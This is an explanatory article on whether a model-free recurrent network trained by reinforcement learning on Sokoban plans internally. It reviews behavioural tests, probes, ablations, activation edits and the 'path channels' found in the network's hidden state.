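# Can model-free reinforcement learning produce mechanisms that are understandable as familiar algorithms?

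## Sokoban, the network, and the claim

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, or *agent*, using rewards and penalties. The agent acts in an environment, and a training algorithm adjusts it so that moves which led to more reward become more likely. A *model-based* agent also has a model that predicts the results of its actions, and a planning procedure that uses the model to try out courses of action before the agent commits to one. A *model-free* agent has neither built in. Its designers supply a neural network, observations and a reward, and the agent learns how to act through training.

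Some model-free agents nevertheless behave as if they planned ahead. We can't tell from behaviour alone whether they plan or have only learned a very large stock of good habits, and the inside of a neural network is a large collection of unlabelled numbers. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability*, the field that tries to work out what computation a network's weights perform, have analysed in unusual detail one such agent that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle.

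Four researchers at FAR.AI made the main claim about the network, first in the preprint *Interpreting learned search* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). They wrote that the learned mechanisms are "far from being inscrutable" and that people can understand them in familiar terms. The subtitle named a transition model and a value function, two standard parts of planning programs. The version published at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2026), has a more guarded abstract. It describes a "planning-like algorithm", attributes only "part of a learned transition model" to the weights, and doesn't mention the value function. The later wording is the safer one to judge the claim by, since even the preprint listed ways in which the network departs from textbook search.

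They hope that if agents built on large language models also search internally, researchers might be able to find, audit and correct the goals those agents pursue.

### Learning from reward alone

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) uses MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, as its example of a model-based agent. Unlike the Sokoban network, MuZero has an explicit model of its environment and a built-in search procedure. It learns the model during training, but people wrote the search procedure, called Monte Carlo tree search, which uses the model to explore possible futures and picks the action with the best predicted long-run consequences.

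In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues at DeepMind tested whether planning would appear without such help. They built a network from standard components, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), and trained it by reward on several puzzle games. After a billion steps of play, it solved 99% of unseen Sokoban levels of ordinary difficulty. For comparison, they retrained an agent built around an explicit model of the environment, and it solved 84%. They judged planning by whether the agent coped with new situations, learned from limited data and did better with more time to compute, but left open what happened inside the network.

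The training signal is thin. At every step the network outputs a probability for each move and one further number, an estimate of the *return*, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …, with γ = 0.97.

The *critic* is the part of the network that produces this estimate, v. After the agent moves, the algorithm compares v with g, a second estimate of the return that includes the rewards actually received. It then shifts the weights in the direction (g − v)∇log π(a), where π(a) is the probability the network gave to move a. This update has no term for boxes, paths or plans, and makes a move more likely if it turned out better than the critic estimated and less likely if it turned out worse.

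### The puzzle

A Sokoban level is a grid of walls and floor with some boxes, an equal number of target squares, and one player. The player moves up, down, left or right. Moving into a box pushes it one square in the same direction, unless a wall or another box is in the way, in which case nothing moves. The player can't pull boxes. The player solves the level when every box is on a target.

Because the player can only push boxes, many moves are irreversible. To push a box left, the player must stand on its right. A box in a corner can never leave it, and a box against a long wall can slide along the wall but never come away, since the player would have to stand inside the wall to push it. If no target lies along that wall, the level becomes unsolvable as soon as the box reaches it, although the player can keep moving. The order of the boxes matters too, because a box already on its target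 may block the way for the next one.

Bush and colleagues cite Joseph Culberson's 1997 proof that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete. This means that the general puzzle, on boards of any size, is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. The proof doesn't apply to any single small board, but it is why people don't expect a simple rule for playing well.

In the FAR.AI version, the agent receives a reward of −0.1 for each step, +1 for putting a box on a target, −1 for taking one off, and +10 for solving the level. If it solves a four-box level in thirty moves without ever taking a box off its target, its total reward is 4 + 10 − 3 = 11. Thirty moves is the median solution length on the ordinary levels, and discounting over that many moves reduces the final bonus of 10 to about 4 at the start. The bonus therefore gives the agent a real but weak incentive, and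 the agent has to learn to forgo quick rewards from easy boxes when taking them would make the level unsolvable.

The levels come from Boxoban, a collection of program-generated levels released by Guez and colleagues. Every level is a 10×10 grid with four boxes and an outer ring of wall, which leaves 8×8 squares to play on. The *unfiltered* set has 900,000 levels for training and more for testing. For the *medium* set, the DeepMind team trained a small DRC, wiped its memory at every step, and kept only freshly generated levels that it could not solve in ten attempts. The 3,332 *hard* levels are those that a stronger DRC, trained on unfiltered and medium levels, failed to solve in ten attempts. These levels are hard for this kind of network, but a person might well rank their difficulty differently.

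### The network

Researchers studying the network's internals have all used DRC(3,3), where the first number is the number of layers and the second is the number of repeats. Its main component is the ConvLSTM, a layer that keeps a memory from one moment to the next and computes with convolutions. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, a *kernel*, across the board and applies the same weights at every square, so any rule the network learns for one square applies to all of them. The kernels in these layers cover 3×3 squares, so each result depends on a square and its eight neighbours, and a detailed pattern such as a path can spread only one square per convolution.

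For each game step, the data flow through the FAR.AI network like this:

- **Board:** a 10×10 image with one coloured pixel per square.
- **Encoder:** two convolutions that turn the image into 32 sheets of numbers, each with one value per square. Every later layer receives this result directly.
- **Recurrent core:** three ConvLSTM layers in a row, each with 32 sheets of its own. These sheets are the *channels*, and learned gates control what each layer stores and passes on.
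- **Repeats:** the board goes through the three layers three times before the agent moves. One pass is a *tick*. The third layer's output feeds back into the first layer at the next tick, and each layer also receives averages and maxima taken over the whole board.
- **Output network:** it flattens the last layer's channels into one long row, passes them through 256 hidden units, and produces the move probabilities and the critic's estimate.

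The network runs nine layers of computation between seeing the board and moving. Its memory carries over to the next game step, where the network runs nine more.

The whole network has 1,285,125 adjustable weights, which is tiny by current standards. About 0.8 million of them are in the output network, which connects each of 3,200 values (10×10 squares times 32 channels) to each of 256 hidden units. The rest of the network, including the recurrent core where any planning would have to happen, has fewer than half a million weights. This small size is a large part of why a weight-by-weight analysis was feasible.

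Most of the evidence comes from two separately trained networks of this design. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues trained and released the first for *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), and the FAR.AI papers of 2025 and 2026 analyze the same network. Bush and colleagues, most of them at the University of Cambridge, trained the second. Both networks learned only from the 900,000 unfiltered levels, but their set-ups differ.

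| | FAR.AI network | Bush et al. agent |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 10×10 colour image, outer wall included | 8×8 grid, each square marked as one of seven types |
| Moves | up, down, left, right | the same four, or stay put |
| Reward per step | −0.1 | −0.01 |
| Training | 2.003 billion steps | 250 million steps |
| Unseen unfiltered levels solved | 99.3% | 97.3% |

The FAR.AI network receives a penalty ten times as large for each step and has no action for standing still, so it can gain extra time to compute only by moving. A number measured on one network therefore doesn't automatically hold for the other. The two lines of work are also not wholly independent, because Adrià Garriga-Alonso of FAR.AI is an author on both. Still, where they agree, their evidence comes from two different sets of weights.

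### What counts as search

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues defined a *plan* as a sequence of future actions. *Search* also requires the program to generate several complete or partial plans, evaluate where they lead, and select the best, so a network could have a plan without searching. The team found no signs that the network kept rival plans side by side and compared them, and concluded with low confidence that it did not search in this sense. The 2025 paper moved well away from that position.

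Taufeeque and colleagues break a classical search algorithm into four parts. The FAR.AI team's own Sokoban solver, which uses the standard search method A*, illustrates these parts well.

The first part is a representation of *states*. In Sokoban, a state is the position of the player and of every box. The second part is the *transition model*, which gives the states that each possible move leads to. Here it is the pushing rule. The third part is a *rule for what to expand*, which determines which of the states found so far to explore next. A* always picks the state with the lowest sum of moves made so far and estimated moves remaining. The FAR.AI team estimated the remaining moves by adding up each box's distance in rows and columns to its nearest target. No box can reach a target in fewer pushes than its distance to the nearest one, so the first solution A* completes is a shortest one.

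The last part is the *value function*, which chooses between plans once the search ends. For A*, it is the length of the path. MuZero uses estimates of future reward gathered while exploring, and the chess engine Stockfish applies a learned evaluation to the final positions it reaches. With all four parts, A* took between a few seconds and fifteen minutes per level on one processor.

*Bidirectional search* explores forward from the start and backward from the goal until the two searches meet. Take a corridor of eight squares in a row, with the player on square 1, a box on square 2 and a target on square 8. The solution is six pushes to the right, which can be recorded by marking "right" on each square the box must leave, from 2 to 7. A forward search starts at the box and marks one square per round, so it takes six rounds. A bidirectional search also works backward from the target, since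 a box that arrives on 8 must have come from 7, and one that arrives on 7 must have come from 6. It marks squares 2 and 7 in the first round, 3 and 6 in the second, and 4 and 5 in the third, which completes the chain.

In a corridor, searching from both ends halves the number of rounds but saves no work, since both methods place six marks. Where paths branch, it also greatly reduces the work. With three options at every step and a solution eight steps long, a forward search may have to follow 3⁸ = 6,561 paths, whereas two searches of four steps each follow 2 × 3⁴ = 162. The reduction in rounds may matter just as much for a network that has a fixed number of ticks before it must move. Bush and colleagues found that the plans forming inside their agent resembled a bidirectional search with many parts growing in parallel.

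### Probes, ablations and interventions

All of this evidence depends on a few methods of examining a network's internals. A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a chosen fact from the network's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. One of Bush and colleagues' probes takes the 32 values that a layer stores for a single square and predicts whether a box will leave that square, and in which direction. It has only 160 weights, and they compared it with a similar probe that was given only the raw board, to check that the answer came from the network and not from the probe's own computation. Even a very accurate probe doesn't show that the network uses the fact the probe reads.

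*Ablation* means removing a part of a network and measuring how much worse the network performs. Taufeeque and colleagues usually replace a part's activations with their average over many episodes, or set selected weights to zero. When they replaced one of the memory gates with its average at the first tick of every step, the FAR.AI network solved 2.66% fewer levels. When they did the same to the layers' hidden state, the values that each layer passes on, it solved none. Ablation shows which parts matter, but not what those parts do.

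A *causal intervention* is a stricter test, in which the researcher changes particular activations or weights and checks whether the behaviour changes as the explanation predicts. If a channel's value at a certain square means "the box here goes down next", then raising that value should make the agent push the box down. If it doesn't, the label is probably wrong. Scoring is harder in Sokoban because some of the pushes a researcher might try to induce would make the level unsolvable, and the network often doesn't follow those edits. For this reason Taufeeque and colleagues reported two scores in 2024: an average over all the edits, and a best case that counts a success if the agent takes any of the alternative directions without an obvious deadlock. For their probe of box directions, the average was 49.3% and the best case was 82.5%.

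## What the network does with extra thinking time

Researchers first suspected that this network plans because of how it played, years before anyone worked out what its weights do. Most definitions of planning require looking ahead with a model. Guez and colleagues objected that this could exclude a network that had learned to imitate a planner almost perfectly, so they defined planning by its effects instead and tested for generalisation, data efficiency and the use of extra thinking time.

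### New levels, few levels and extra boxes

To test generalisation, they trained several kinds of network on the unfiltered Sokoban levels and measured how many unseen levels each one solved.

| Network | After 20 million steps | After 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet | 14% | 96% |
| Plain convolutional network | 25% | 92% |
| I2A | 21% | 84% |
| LSTM without a board layout | 5% | 74% |

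The ResNet is a deep convolutional network with no memory from one move to the next. I2A (Imagination-Augmented Agents) has an explicit model of its environment. Its designers originally reported 90%, and Guez and colleagues attributed the lower figure in the table to differences in training, but the DRC beats both figures. The table also shows that a network can solve nearly all of these levels without a memory or a model. The DRC leads the ResNet by 66 percentage points early in training and by three at the end.

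To test data efficiency, the researchers cut the training set from 900,000 levels to 10,000 and compared DRC(3,3) with DRC(1,1), a smaller version with one layer that runs once per move. The larger network did 6.5 percentage points worse on unseen levels than on its training levels, and the smaller one did 33.5 points worse. They also tested the networks on levels with more than the four boxes used in training. With seven boxes, performance fell by 3.5 points for DRC(3,3) and 18.5 for DRC(1,1). I2A's designers had reported a drop of 34 points in the same set-up.

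These results rule out the possibility that the network memorised levels, but it could still be using good general rules. In a convolutional network, a rule for steering a box around a corner works as well for the seventh box as for the first.

### Six more steps

The remaining test, on extra time, is the one later work built on. Guez and colleagues took trained networks and held the agent still for up to ten steps at the start of each level. During each *thinking step*, the network sees the same board again and runs its three ticks. The success rate on medium levels rose by about 5 percentage points, measured with five networks on the same 5,000 levels. A simpler recurrent network, a fully connected LSTM, did not improve.

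The weights were fixed and the board did not change, so neither learning nor new information can explain the gain. Something in the network's memory was still improving when the agent would normally have had to move.

Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave (2024) repeated the experiment with the FAR.AI network in *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, giving it between 0 and 16 thinking steps on 50,000 medium levels. Its success rate rose from 76.6% to a peak of 81.3% at six steps. Beyond six it levelled off or fell slightly, according to the team's plain-language summary, *Pacing Outside the Box* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024).

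In their 2026 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the same 4.7% to showing the network the first board ten times, but the correct number is six. Ten was the maximum in the DeepMind experiment, and they seem to have mixed up the two numbers.

The net gain from six thinking steps combines new successes with new failures. The network solved 6.87% of all levels only with the extra steps (about three in ten of its earlier failures) and 2.23% only without them (about three in a hundred of its earlier successes). In half of all levels, it solved the puzzle and earned the same return with or without the extra steps.

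The levels that the network fails only when given more thinking time make it harder to call this process a search. A program such as A* doesn't lose a solution by running longer, but extra ticks in this network can apparently replace a good plan with a worse one. Among human-made levels from outside Boxoban, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues found one that the network solved with up to 16 thinking steps and failed with 32 or more, and another that it solved only with 128. On most of those level collections, two to four steps helped somewhat and further steps brought no more benefit.

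Explicit search makes better use of a large time budget. In tests by Guez and colleagues, a tree search program guided by a small DRC solved 94% of the hard levels in ten hours, while their best network on its own solved 80% in under 48 minutes.

### Boxes pushed too early

The failures that extra thinking time prevents mostly come from acting too quickly. In one medium-difficulty level, the FAR.AI network first pushed a convenient box one square to the right. It then went back for another box, but by then a third could no longer reach its target. When given six thinking steps, the network pushed the boxes in a different order and solved the level.

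The same pattern holds on average. In levels that the network solved only with six thinking steps, it put the first three boxes on their targets later than it had without the extra time, and the fourth one sooner. Across all levels, however, thinking steps made every box arrive sooner. So the extra time delays the early boxes specifically in levels where placing them quickly would have led to failure. Levels that needed more thinking steps also tended to have longer shortest solutions, although they took A* only slightly more work to solve.

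The reward function favors acting quickly. If the usual penalty applied to six idle steps, they would lower the agent's discounted return by just under 0.6 on every level. The agent would solve about 4.6 more levels in every hundred, which would add less than 0.2 per level, since the discounted final bonus is about 4. Rewards for the last boxes and the penalties avoided by solving a level add a little, but on this rough count not enough to offset the 0.6 loss. The gain is smaller still on the training levels, which the network almost always solves. Waiting would therefore raise the return only if the agent did it selectively, on the levels where it needs the extra time.

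### Pacing

The FAR.AI network appears to wait selectively. In another medium level, the agent walked down, up, down, up and down again before touching a box, then solved the puzzle. When given six thinking steps, it went straight to the first box and played the same solution. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues call this *pacing* and propose that the network, which can't stand still, does it to gain time to compute.

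To study it, the team looked for *cycles*, sequences of moves that return the whole board, including the player, to an earlier state. They found 13,702 separate cycles on the medium levels, most of which began within the first five steps. That timing fits the proposal, since a plan is most useful before the first push. But it would also fit an agent that wanders until it has something to do, so the team ran several more experiments to tell the two explanations apart.

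In one test, the network got six thinking steps at the start, and about 75% of the early cycles disappeared. If the cycles were a fixed habit of opening play, they should have remained. DRC(1,1) also paces, and about 60% of its early cycles disappeared.

In another experiment, they replaced each cycle with the same number of thinking steps, during which the player stands still. In 82% of cases, the network started no new cycle for at least that many steps afterwards. In at least 60%, the game then went through the same positions as it had after the original cycle for at least 30 steps, the length of a typical solution. The walking itself therefore probably doesn't matter, for instance by showing the network the board with the player in different places.

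They also measured the quality of the plan by the *F1 score* of their probe of box directions, which combines the share of predicted pushes that are correct with the share of actual pushes that the probe finds. The score was 51% at the start of cycles and 68% outside them. During cycles it rose by 1.40 percentage points per step, compared with 0.84 for moves at comparable times in levels without a cycle. Pacing therefore occurs when the plan is poor, and the plan improves during it.

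This last comparison is weaker than it looks because the team matched the moves by their time in the level but not by the level's difficulty. A difficult level could produce both a poor plan and a confused walk, and a poor plan has more room to improve than a good one.

The loops could also come from the agent acting on unfinished plans. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues built a small level with one box and two equally good routes for the player. The agent took three steps to the right, went back to where it had started and then went left. It seems to have set off on one plan and turned round when the plan changed. An agent like this will walk in circles without having learned to delay on purpose. Thinking steps will remove these circles too, because the plan settles before the first move. Both replacement experiments fit this explanation as well as they fit deliberate pacing.

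Calling the pacing "deliberate" is also questionable. The team trained a probe to detect from the activations whether the agent was in a cycle, and it scored 31.0%, compared with 12.8% for always answering yes. They concluded that the network does not represent whether it is pacing. The loops could still be useful, and training could have reinforced them for that reason, but saying "the network decides to take time to think" goes beyond the evidence.

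### When the benefit appears in training

The network learns to use extra thinking time early in training. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues compared, throughout training, the network's success with eight thinking steps and with none. The benefit was already strong after 70 million training steps, less than 4% of the total. If the ability had been a by-product of very long training, it might have had little to do with how the network normally plays.

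From there, the benefit of extra thinking time kept growing on hard levels and slowly shrank on medium ones. Part of the decline must be because there were fewer failures left to fix, since the network solved 47.9% of medium levels without extra time after 100 million steps and 76.6% at the end. The team also speculates that the network may have learned when it needs to pace, giving itself some of the time that the experimenters would otherwise have given it.

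Bush and colleagues examined the early period more closely in their separately trained agent, saving a copy of the network after every million steps for the first 50 million. For each copy, they trained new probes to read the planned movements of the player and the boxes, and counted how many of 1,000 medium levels the copy failed normally but solved when given five thinking steps first. Copies whose plans the probes could read more accurately gained more from the extra time. The gain also correlated with how much the decoded plan improved over the fifteen extra ticks.

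That connects the agent's behaviour to something inside the network, which the earlier studies had not done. But the evidence is a correlation across 50 snapshots of a single training run. The agent was getting better at almost everything during that run, so any two abilities that develop early would show some correlation. The count also leaves out levels that the agent solves without the extra time but fails with it. In the FAR.AI network, there was about one of these for every three that the agent solved only with the extra time.

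### Why behaviour can't settle the question

The behavioural test that comes closest to showing a search uses levels that Bush and colleagues built by hand. In these levels, a corridor has one entrance, with a box and a target at its far end. Another target sits at the entrance with a box beside it, and the agent starts next to that box. Pushing this box onto the nearby target earns a quick reward but permanently blocks the corridor, so the agent has to push it out of the way first.

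They made 80 such levels for each of four corridor lengths and counted the thinking steps the agent needed to solve at least half of them. For corridors of 2, 6, 10 and 14 squares, it needed 0, 1, 2 and 3 steps, roughly one more for every four squares. On a similar set of 200 levels, the agent solved none without thinking time and the great majority with it. One would expect this from a search that works backward from the far end and detects, on reaching the entrance, that the player has to get through.

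But we would expect the same result from a simpler mechanism. Detail spreads through this network only square by square, so any rule that depends on the far end of a corridor takes longer to work when the corridor is longer. The network could have learned that a square next to an unfinished box must stay open, and that a corridor square must stay open if the one next to it must. This information would pass along the corridor a few squares per step until it reached the entrance and prevented the bad push. Such a network would solve these levels, improve with extra thinking time and need more of it for longer corridors, without ever forming a sequence of moves or comparing two sequences.

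Performance on difficult levels doesn't distinguish between the possibilities either. The FAR.AI team also trained a ResNet with more than twice as many weights as the DRC. The ResNet recomputes everything from scratch at each move and can't use thinking steps. At the end of training, it solved 97.9% of unfiltered levels and 26.2% of hard ones, compared with 99.3% and 42.8% for the DRC. But when the team compared copies of the two networks from different points in training, those that did equally well on unfiltered levels also did about equally well on medium and hard ones. The DRC is better at Sokoban, but on this evidence it isn't especially better at the levels that ought to need the most planning.

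Guez and colleagues concluded that their networks learn an algorithm for approximate planning. That is a fair reading under their definition, which deliberately sets the mechanism aside. Bush and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which an agent plans only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. A network could improve after five idle steps without doing any of this, so they examined its activations.

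## How the plan is stored and turned into a move

Before looking for a plan in the activations, Bush and colleagues guessed that the agent would plan with facts about single squares, and they chose two facts of this kind to look for. They guessed this because what happens on a square in Sokoban depends only on that square and the ones around it, and because each layer of the network keeps 32 values for every square.

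### Two facts about every square

The *agent approach direction* of a square is the direction from which the player will next step onto it. The *box push direction* is the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Each is up, down, left or right, or "never" if the event doesn't happen again in the game. In the corridor with a box on square 2 and a target on square 8, the box push direction is "right" on squares 2 to 7 and "never" everywhere else. After the first push, square 2 also changes to "never", because no box will leave it again. The values depend on what the agent does later, so researchers can fill them in only once the game is over.

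The team trained a 160-weight probe for each fact and each layer on 3,000 games and tested it on 1,000 others. The probe has 32 weights for each of the five answers, and its prediction is the answer with the highest score. It has no access to the neighbouring squares, so it can't trace a route by itself.

Most squares have the value "never", so a probe that always gave that answer would usually be right. The team therefore used the *macro F1* score, which averages the F1 scores for the five answers so that rare answers count as much as common ones. *Interpreting planning in model-free RL*, Bush's plain-language summary, gives scores above 0.8 for the player's approach and above 0.86 for box pushes in every layer. Probes of the same size that read the raw board scored 0.2 and 0.25.

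Those baselines are weak because one square of the raw board shows only a wall, a box or an empty floor, which can't reveal a direction. A fairer comparison gives both probes the 3×3 patch around the square. When the five scores Bush and colleagues report for each probe are averaged, the raw-board probe reaches about 0.52 for box pushes and the network's probes about 0.94. A square's immediate surroundings therefore give some information about the direction, but the network holds much more.

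A network could pass the corridor levels by marking the squares that must stay open, without storing any moves. Probes could not read directions from such a network. But probes that predicted only whether the player or a box would use a square scored only slightly higher than those that also predicted the direction, so the network does store the directions.

### A map with arrows

They also tested a more obvious way to store a plan, as a list of moves such as left, left, up, right. They trained much larger probes, with 10,240 weights, which read a whole layer at once and predicted the agent's move one to ten steps ahead. These did only slightly better than probes given the raw board. The network doesn't keep a list of coming moves, at least in a form that a linear probe can read.

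The stored plan looks more like a map with arrows on it. When the team decoded both facts for every square and drew them on the board, the arrows mostly joined up into routes from boxes to targets and paths for the player to walk. The map doesn't show the order of events, such as which box goes first or which path the player takes where two cross.

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for the missing order in the FAR.AI network. They trained probes to predict which box the agent would move next and which target it would fill next, with F1 scores of 74.2% and 54.3%. But editing the activations to change the probes' outputs rarely changed the agent's behaviour to match. It worked in 15.1% of cases for the box and 13.2% for the target, even when a case counted as a success if any of the alternatives worked. The network partly encodes this information but doesn't seem to act on it in the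 form the probes detect.

Bush and colleagues next checked whether the map improves with extra time. They held the agent still for five steps at the start of 1,000 games, decoded the map after each of the fifteen ticks, and compared each map with what the agent went on to do. The macro F1 rose over the fifteen ticks for both facts in all three layers. If the network simply looked up a stored response to the board, there would be little reason for the score to rise after the first pass. The score measures whether the agent follows the map, not whether the map leads to a solution, so an agent that carried out a bad plan would still score well.

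Two observations suggest that the network works out the boxes' routes first and the player's route afterwards. The map has more mistakes in the player's route than in the boxes' routes, mostly where the player walks without pushing a box. When the team removed the player from the board, arrows still formed between boxes and targets. In some of these levels the routes disappeared after many steps, and the team couldn't explain why.

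### Redrawing the arrows

None of this shows that the agent uses the map. To find out, the team changed the arrows and watched what the agent did. If g stands for the 32 values at a square and w for the probe's 32 weights for some answer, the probe's score for that answer is w·g. The edit adds the weights to the values:

g′ = g + w

This raises the score by w·w, which is always positive, so the square now reads more strongly as, say, "down".

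The researchers designed 25 levels of each of two kinds by hand, then rotated and mirrored each design to get eight versions, or 200 levels per kind. In the first kind, the player can walk to the boxes by a short path or a long one. In the second, three boxes sit next to their targets and the player can push the fourth along a short route or a long one. Without edits, the agent takes the short option. At every step, the researchers wrote "never" on the squares of the short option. They also wrote one arrow at the start of the long option until the agent had followed it. An edit succeeded only if the agent then solved the level by the long option. For comparison, they made the same edits with random weights of similar size.

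| Layer edited | Player takes the long path | With random weights | Box takes the long route | With random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits worked surprisingly often, presumably because a strong enough disturbance along the short path sometimes puts the agent off it, whatever the disturbance represents. Their results also varied widely. For the player, the standard deviation across the five sets of random weights was about as large as the average. The first-layer result for boxes, 25 points above the random edits, is therefore much less convincing than the third-layer result, which is 76 points above them.

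When the team left out the "never" marks and wrote only the arrow, fewer edits worked, and the drop was much larger for the player than for the boxes. They concluded that the player's path depends more on avoiding certain squares. Weak edits changed little, and very strong ones pushed the activations so far from their normal range that the agent stopped responding sensibly.

Improving the agent's play is a stricter test than causing detours, because detours are easier to cause. The team used the 200 corridor levels that the agent always fails without thinking time because it pushes the nearest box into the entrance. They wrote an arrow either on the entrance square, as if the player were going to walk through it, or on the box, directing it out of the way. Both kinds of edit could make the agent solve levels it would otherwise have failed. Player arrows worked well in the second layer, where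 box arrows did no better than random edits, but box arrows were more effective than player arrows in the third layer. The team suggests that the network detects conflicts between the player's path and the boxes' routes in the second layer or just after it. This is only a guess from the pattern of successes, and the player arrow could instead work by marking the entrance as a square to keep clear.

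### The same test on hard levels

These hand-made levels have two clear options and few other complications. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues tested their probes on the *hard* levels, at any point in the game except the first five steps, which they left out because the plan was still forming. The probes read 192 values per square, the whole state of all three layers. The box probe had an F1 score of 86.4% and predicted at least 90% of box moves up to 50 steps ahead. The player probe had an F1 score of 72.3%.

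They also used a more careful edit. Adding the same weights everywhere pushes some squares too far and others not far enough. Their edit makes the smallest change to the activations h that lifts the probe's score for the wanted direction to a chosen level α, and makes no change if the score is already there:

h′ = h + p · max(0, α − p·h) / (p·p)

Here p is the probe's weights for that direction. They also set the scores for the other four answers to zero.

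For each arrow, the researchers tried all three other directions, which gave about 24,000 edits, or 8,000 groups of three for the best-case score. The best-case score was 20.7% for player edits, compared with 82.5% for box edits. Averaged over all edits, the player edits scored 7.1%.

This is consistent with the 90 to 99% that Bush and colleagues achieved for the player, because the experiments differed. The hand-made levels offered a free choice between two walks, and the edits covered the whole short path at every step. On hard levels, the team changed only one square, and the squares around it still held the old plan. The player's next step is also often part of a push, in which case the box's route largely determines it.

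The FAR.AI team's small test levels support this explanation. In a level with one box and two equally good walks to it, they wrote the player's arrows for one walk on the first step, and the agent followed that walk to the end. In an almost empty level, they wrote arrows for a box instead and kept rewriting them for four steps. The agent followed the arrows for those four steps, then switched to a shorter route on the fifth, when the edits had stopped. So the network keeps working on its plan as it plays and can depart from arrows already written.

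### Channels that need no probe

A probe combines many values, and it isn't obvious why a network would spread a simple arrow over 32 or 192 numbers. In their 2026 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues looked at individual channels instead and found that many were already maps of arrows, each for a single direction.

Each recurrent layer keeps two sets of 32 sheets, or channels: a *cell state*, which serves as its memory, and a *hidden state*, which is a filtered copy that it passes on. Bush and colleagues had read the cell state. The FAR.AI team concentrated on the hidden state because ablating it left the network unable to solve any level, whereas the same ablation of the cell state lowered the solve rate by only 21%. The team inspected all 96 hidden-state channels across the three layers by eye.

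| Group | Channels | What the channels show |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | squares that a box will leave in one given direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | squares that the player will leave in one given direction |
| Combined path | 29 | a mixture of two or more directions |
| Grid next action | 4 | the player's very next move, marked at its own square |
| Pooled next action | 4 | the same move, marked on every square |
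| Entity | 8 | mostly targets, sometimes also boxes or the player |
| No label | 21 | nothing the team could identify |

The first three groups are the 59 *path channels*, which hold the plan. The other 37 channels include 21 that have no label and are still unexplained. Among the box channels, three stand for up, six for down, five for left and six for right.

The channels are less regular than the table suggests. Some mark squares with large negative values instead of positive ones. Many store the map shifted one square up or to the left, which doesn't hurt the network as long as the later weights account for the shift. To find each channel's shift, the team tried moving the channel by up to two squares in every direction and kept the position where a simple regression best predicted its values. If the agent that Bush and colleagues trained has similar shifts, they would explain why its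 probes did somewhat better when their input included a square's neighbours.

The same regression also helps check the labels. It used five facts visible on the board, such as where the boxes are, and twelve facts about future moves. Its predictions had a correlation of 66% with the actual values of the box channels and 51% with those of the agent channels. With the visible facts alone, the correlations fell to 21% and 13%. The team writes that these lower figures stay under 20% for every channel, but the figure is 21% for the box channels and 71% for the entity channels. The high figure for the entity channels is expected because they mark targets. For the path channels, the predictions are still much better when the future moves are included.

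One person's labels for 96 pictures could also reflect wishful thinking, so the team wrote a procedure that labels channels automatically and ran it on four more networks they had trained from different random starts. It labels a channel if the channel's values alone almost perfectly separate squares with a certain future move from squares without it. All four networks had box and agent channels in roughly similar numbers, 21 to 28 for boxes and 6 to 8 for the player. On the original network, however, the procedure found 31 box channels where the team had found 20 by hand. The exact counts therefore depend on the method and are less certain than the kinds of channel found.

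### One square, two directions

A single arrow per square isn't enough when two boxes have to cross the same square at different times. Suppose one box must cross square X going right, and another must cross it later going down. The box push direction of X is then "right", because it records only the next push. A probe trained on it can't show the later "down".

The network stores its plan in two sets of channels. *Short-term* channels predict moves up to about ten steps ahead, and *long-term* channels predict moves from about ten steps ahead to the end of the game. Seven of the 20 box channels and one of the ten agent channels are long-term.

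Before the first box arrives, the short-term "right" channel and the long-term "down" channel are both active at X. The long-term channel is already feeding into the short-term "down" channel, but the short-term "right" channel keeps this input out by sending a strong negative signal to the gate that controls how much the short-term "down" channel takes in.

Then the player pushes the first box off X. At the next tick the network receives a new image, with the player and the box one square further on. Some of the weights that process the image respond to the player or a box with the opposite sign to a planned move, so they cancel the arrow for the move just made. With "right" gone from X, the negative signal stops, the gate opens, and "down" passes from the long-term channel into the short-term one, which makes the second push the next move planned for that square.

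Taufeeque and colleagues checked this by averaging over many squares where a box was pushed right and a later push went down, and the gate behaved as described. In three of the four directions, the long-term channel then fades as the short-term one takes over, but the "up" channel stays active. Two time bands record order only coarsely. If three boxes crossed X in three directions, the long-term channels could hold the last two arrows together, but nothing in this scheme would show which came first.

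### Do the labels hold up?

The team first tested the grouping by erasing what a chosen set of channels had stored over several steps. They set each chosen channel's previous value to zero and recomputed it from the previous observation alone, leaving the other channels unchanged. The chosen channels therefore kept only what the network can work out in a single game step. Doing this to all 59 path channels reduced the share of medium levels solved by 57.6%, while doing it to the 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5%. To compare equal numbers of channels, they repeated the test on a random 37 of the path channels, and the drop was 41.3%, about four times the drop for the other 37.

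So most of the memory that matters is in the path channels, though the 10.5% shows that some of it is elsewhere. The network probably kept solving some levels without any remembered plan because it can rebuild part of one from the board in the nine layers it runs at each step. But the test only separates channels that matter for memory from those that don't, so the drop would be just as large if a label such as "box goes down" were wrong.

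To test the labels, the team edited channels in 10,000 situations to try to make the agent take a different move, and counted how often they could force at least one alternative.

| What the team edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Pooled next action channels | 99.7% |
| Grid next action channels | 98.9% |
| Box and agent channels together | 88.1% |
| Box channels | 86.3% |
| Agent channels | 53.2% |
| Box probe from 2024 | 82.5% |
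| Agent probe from 2024 | 20.7% |

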